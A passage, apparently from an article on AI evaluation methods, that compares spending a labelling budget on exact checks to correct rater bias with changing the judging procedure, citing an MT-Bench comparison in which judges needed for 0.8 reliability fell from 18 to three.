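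The developer could instead trade the same 2,000 labels for 100 exact checks, at 20 labels per check. On those 100 items, the developer would calculate how far the raters' labels exceed X's true lead on average, then subtract that amount from the result for all 500. The typical error would fall to about 0.24. Most of the remaining error would come from estimating that average excess with only 100 checks, so more checks would reduce it further.

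Changing the rater's task can save more than any of these purchases. On identical MT-Bench questions, Anand compared a generic scoring guide with the benchmark's own procedure, which has different instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three, at no extra cost per judgment. The test changed all three features at once, so it doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed. A correct reference answer would at least give a judge something to rely on besides a confident tone, but someone has to write and check it.
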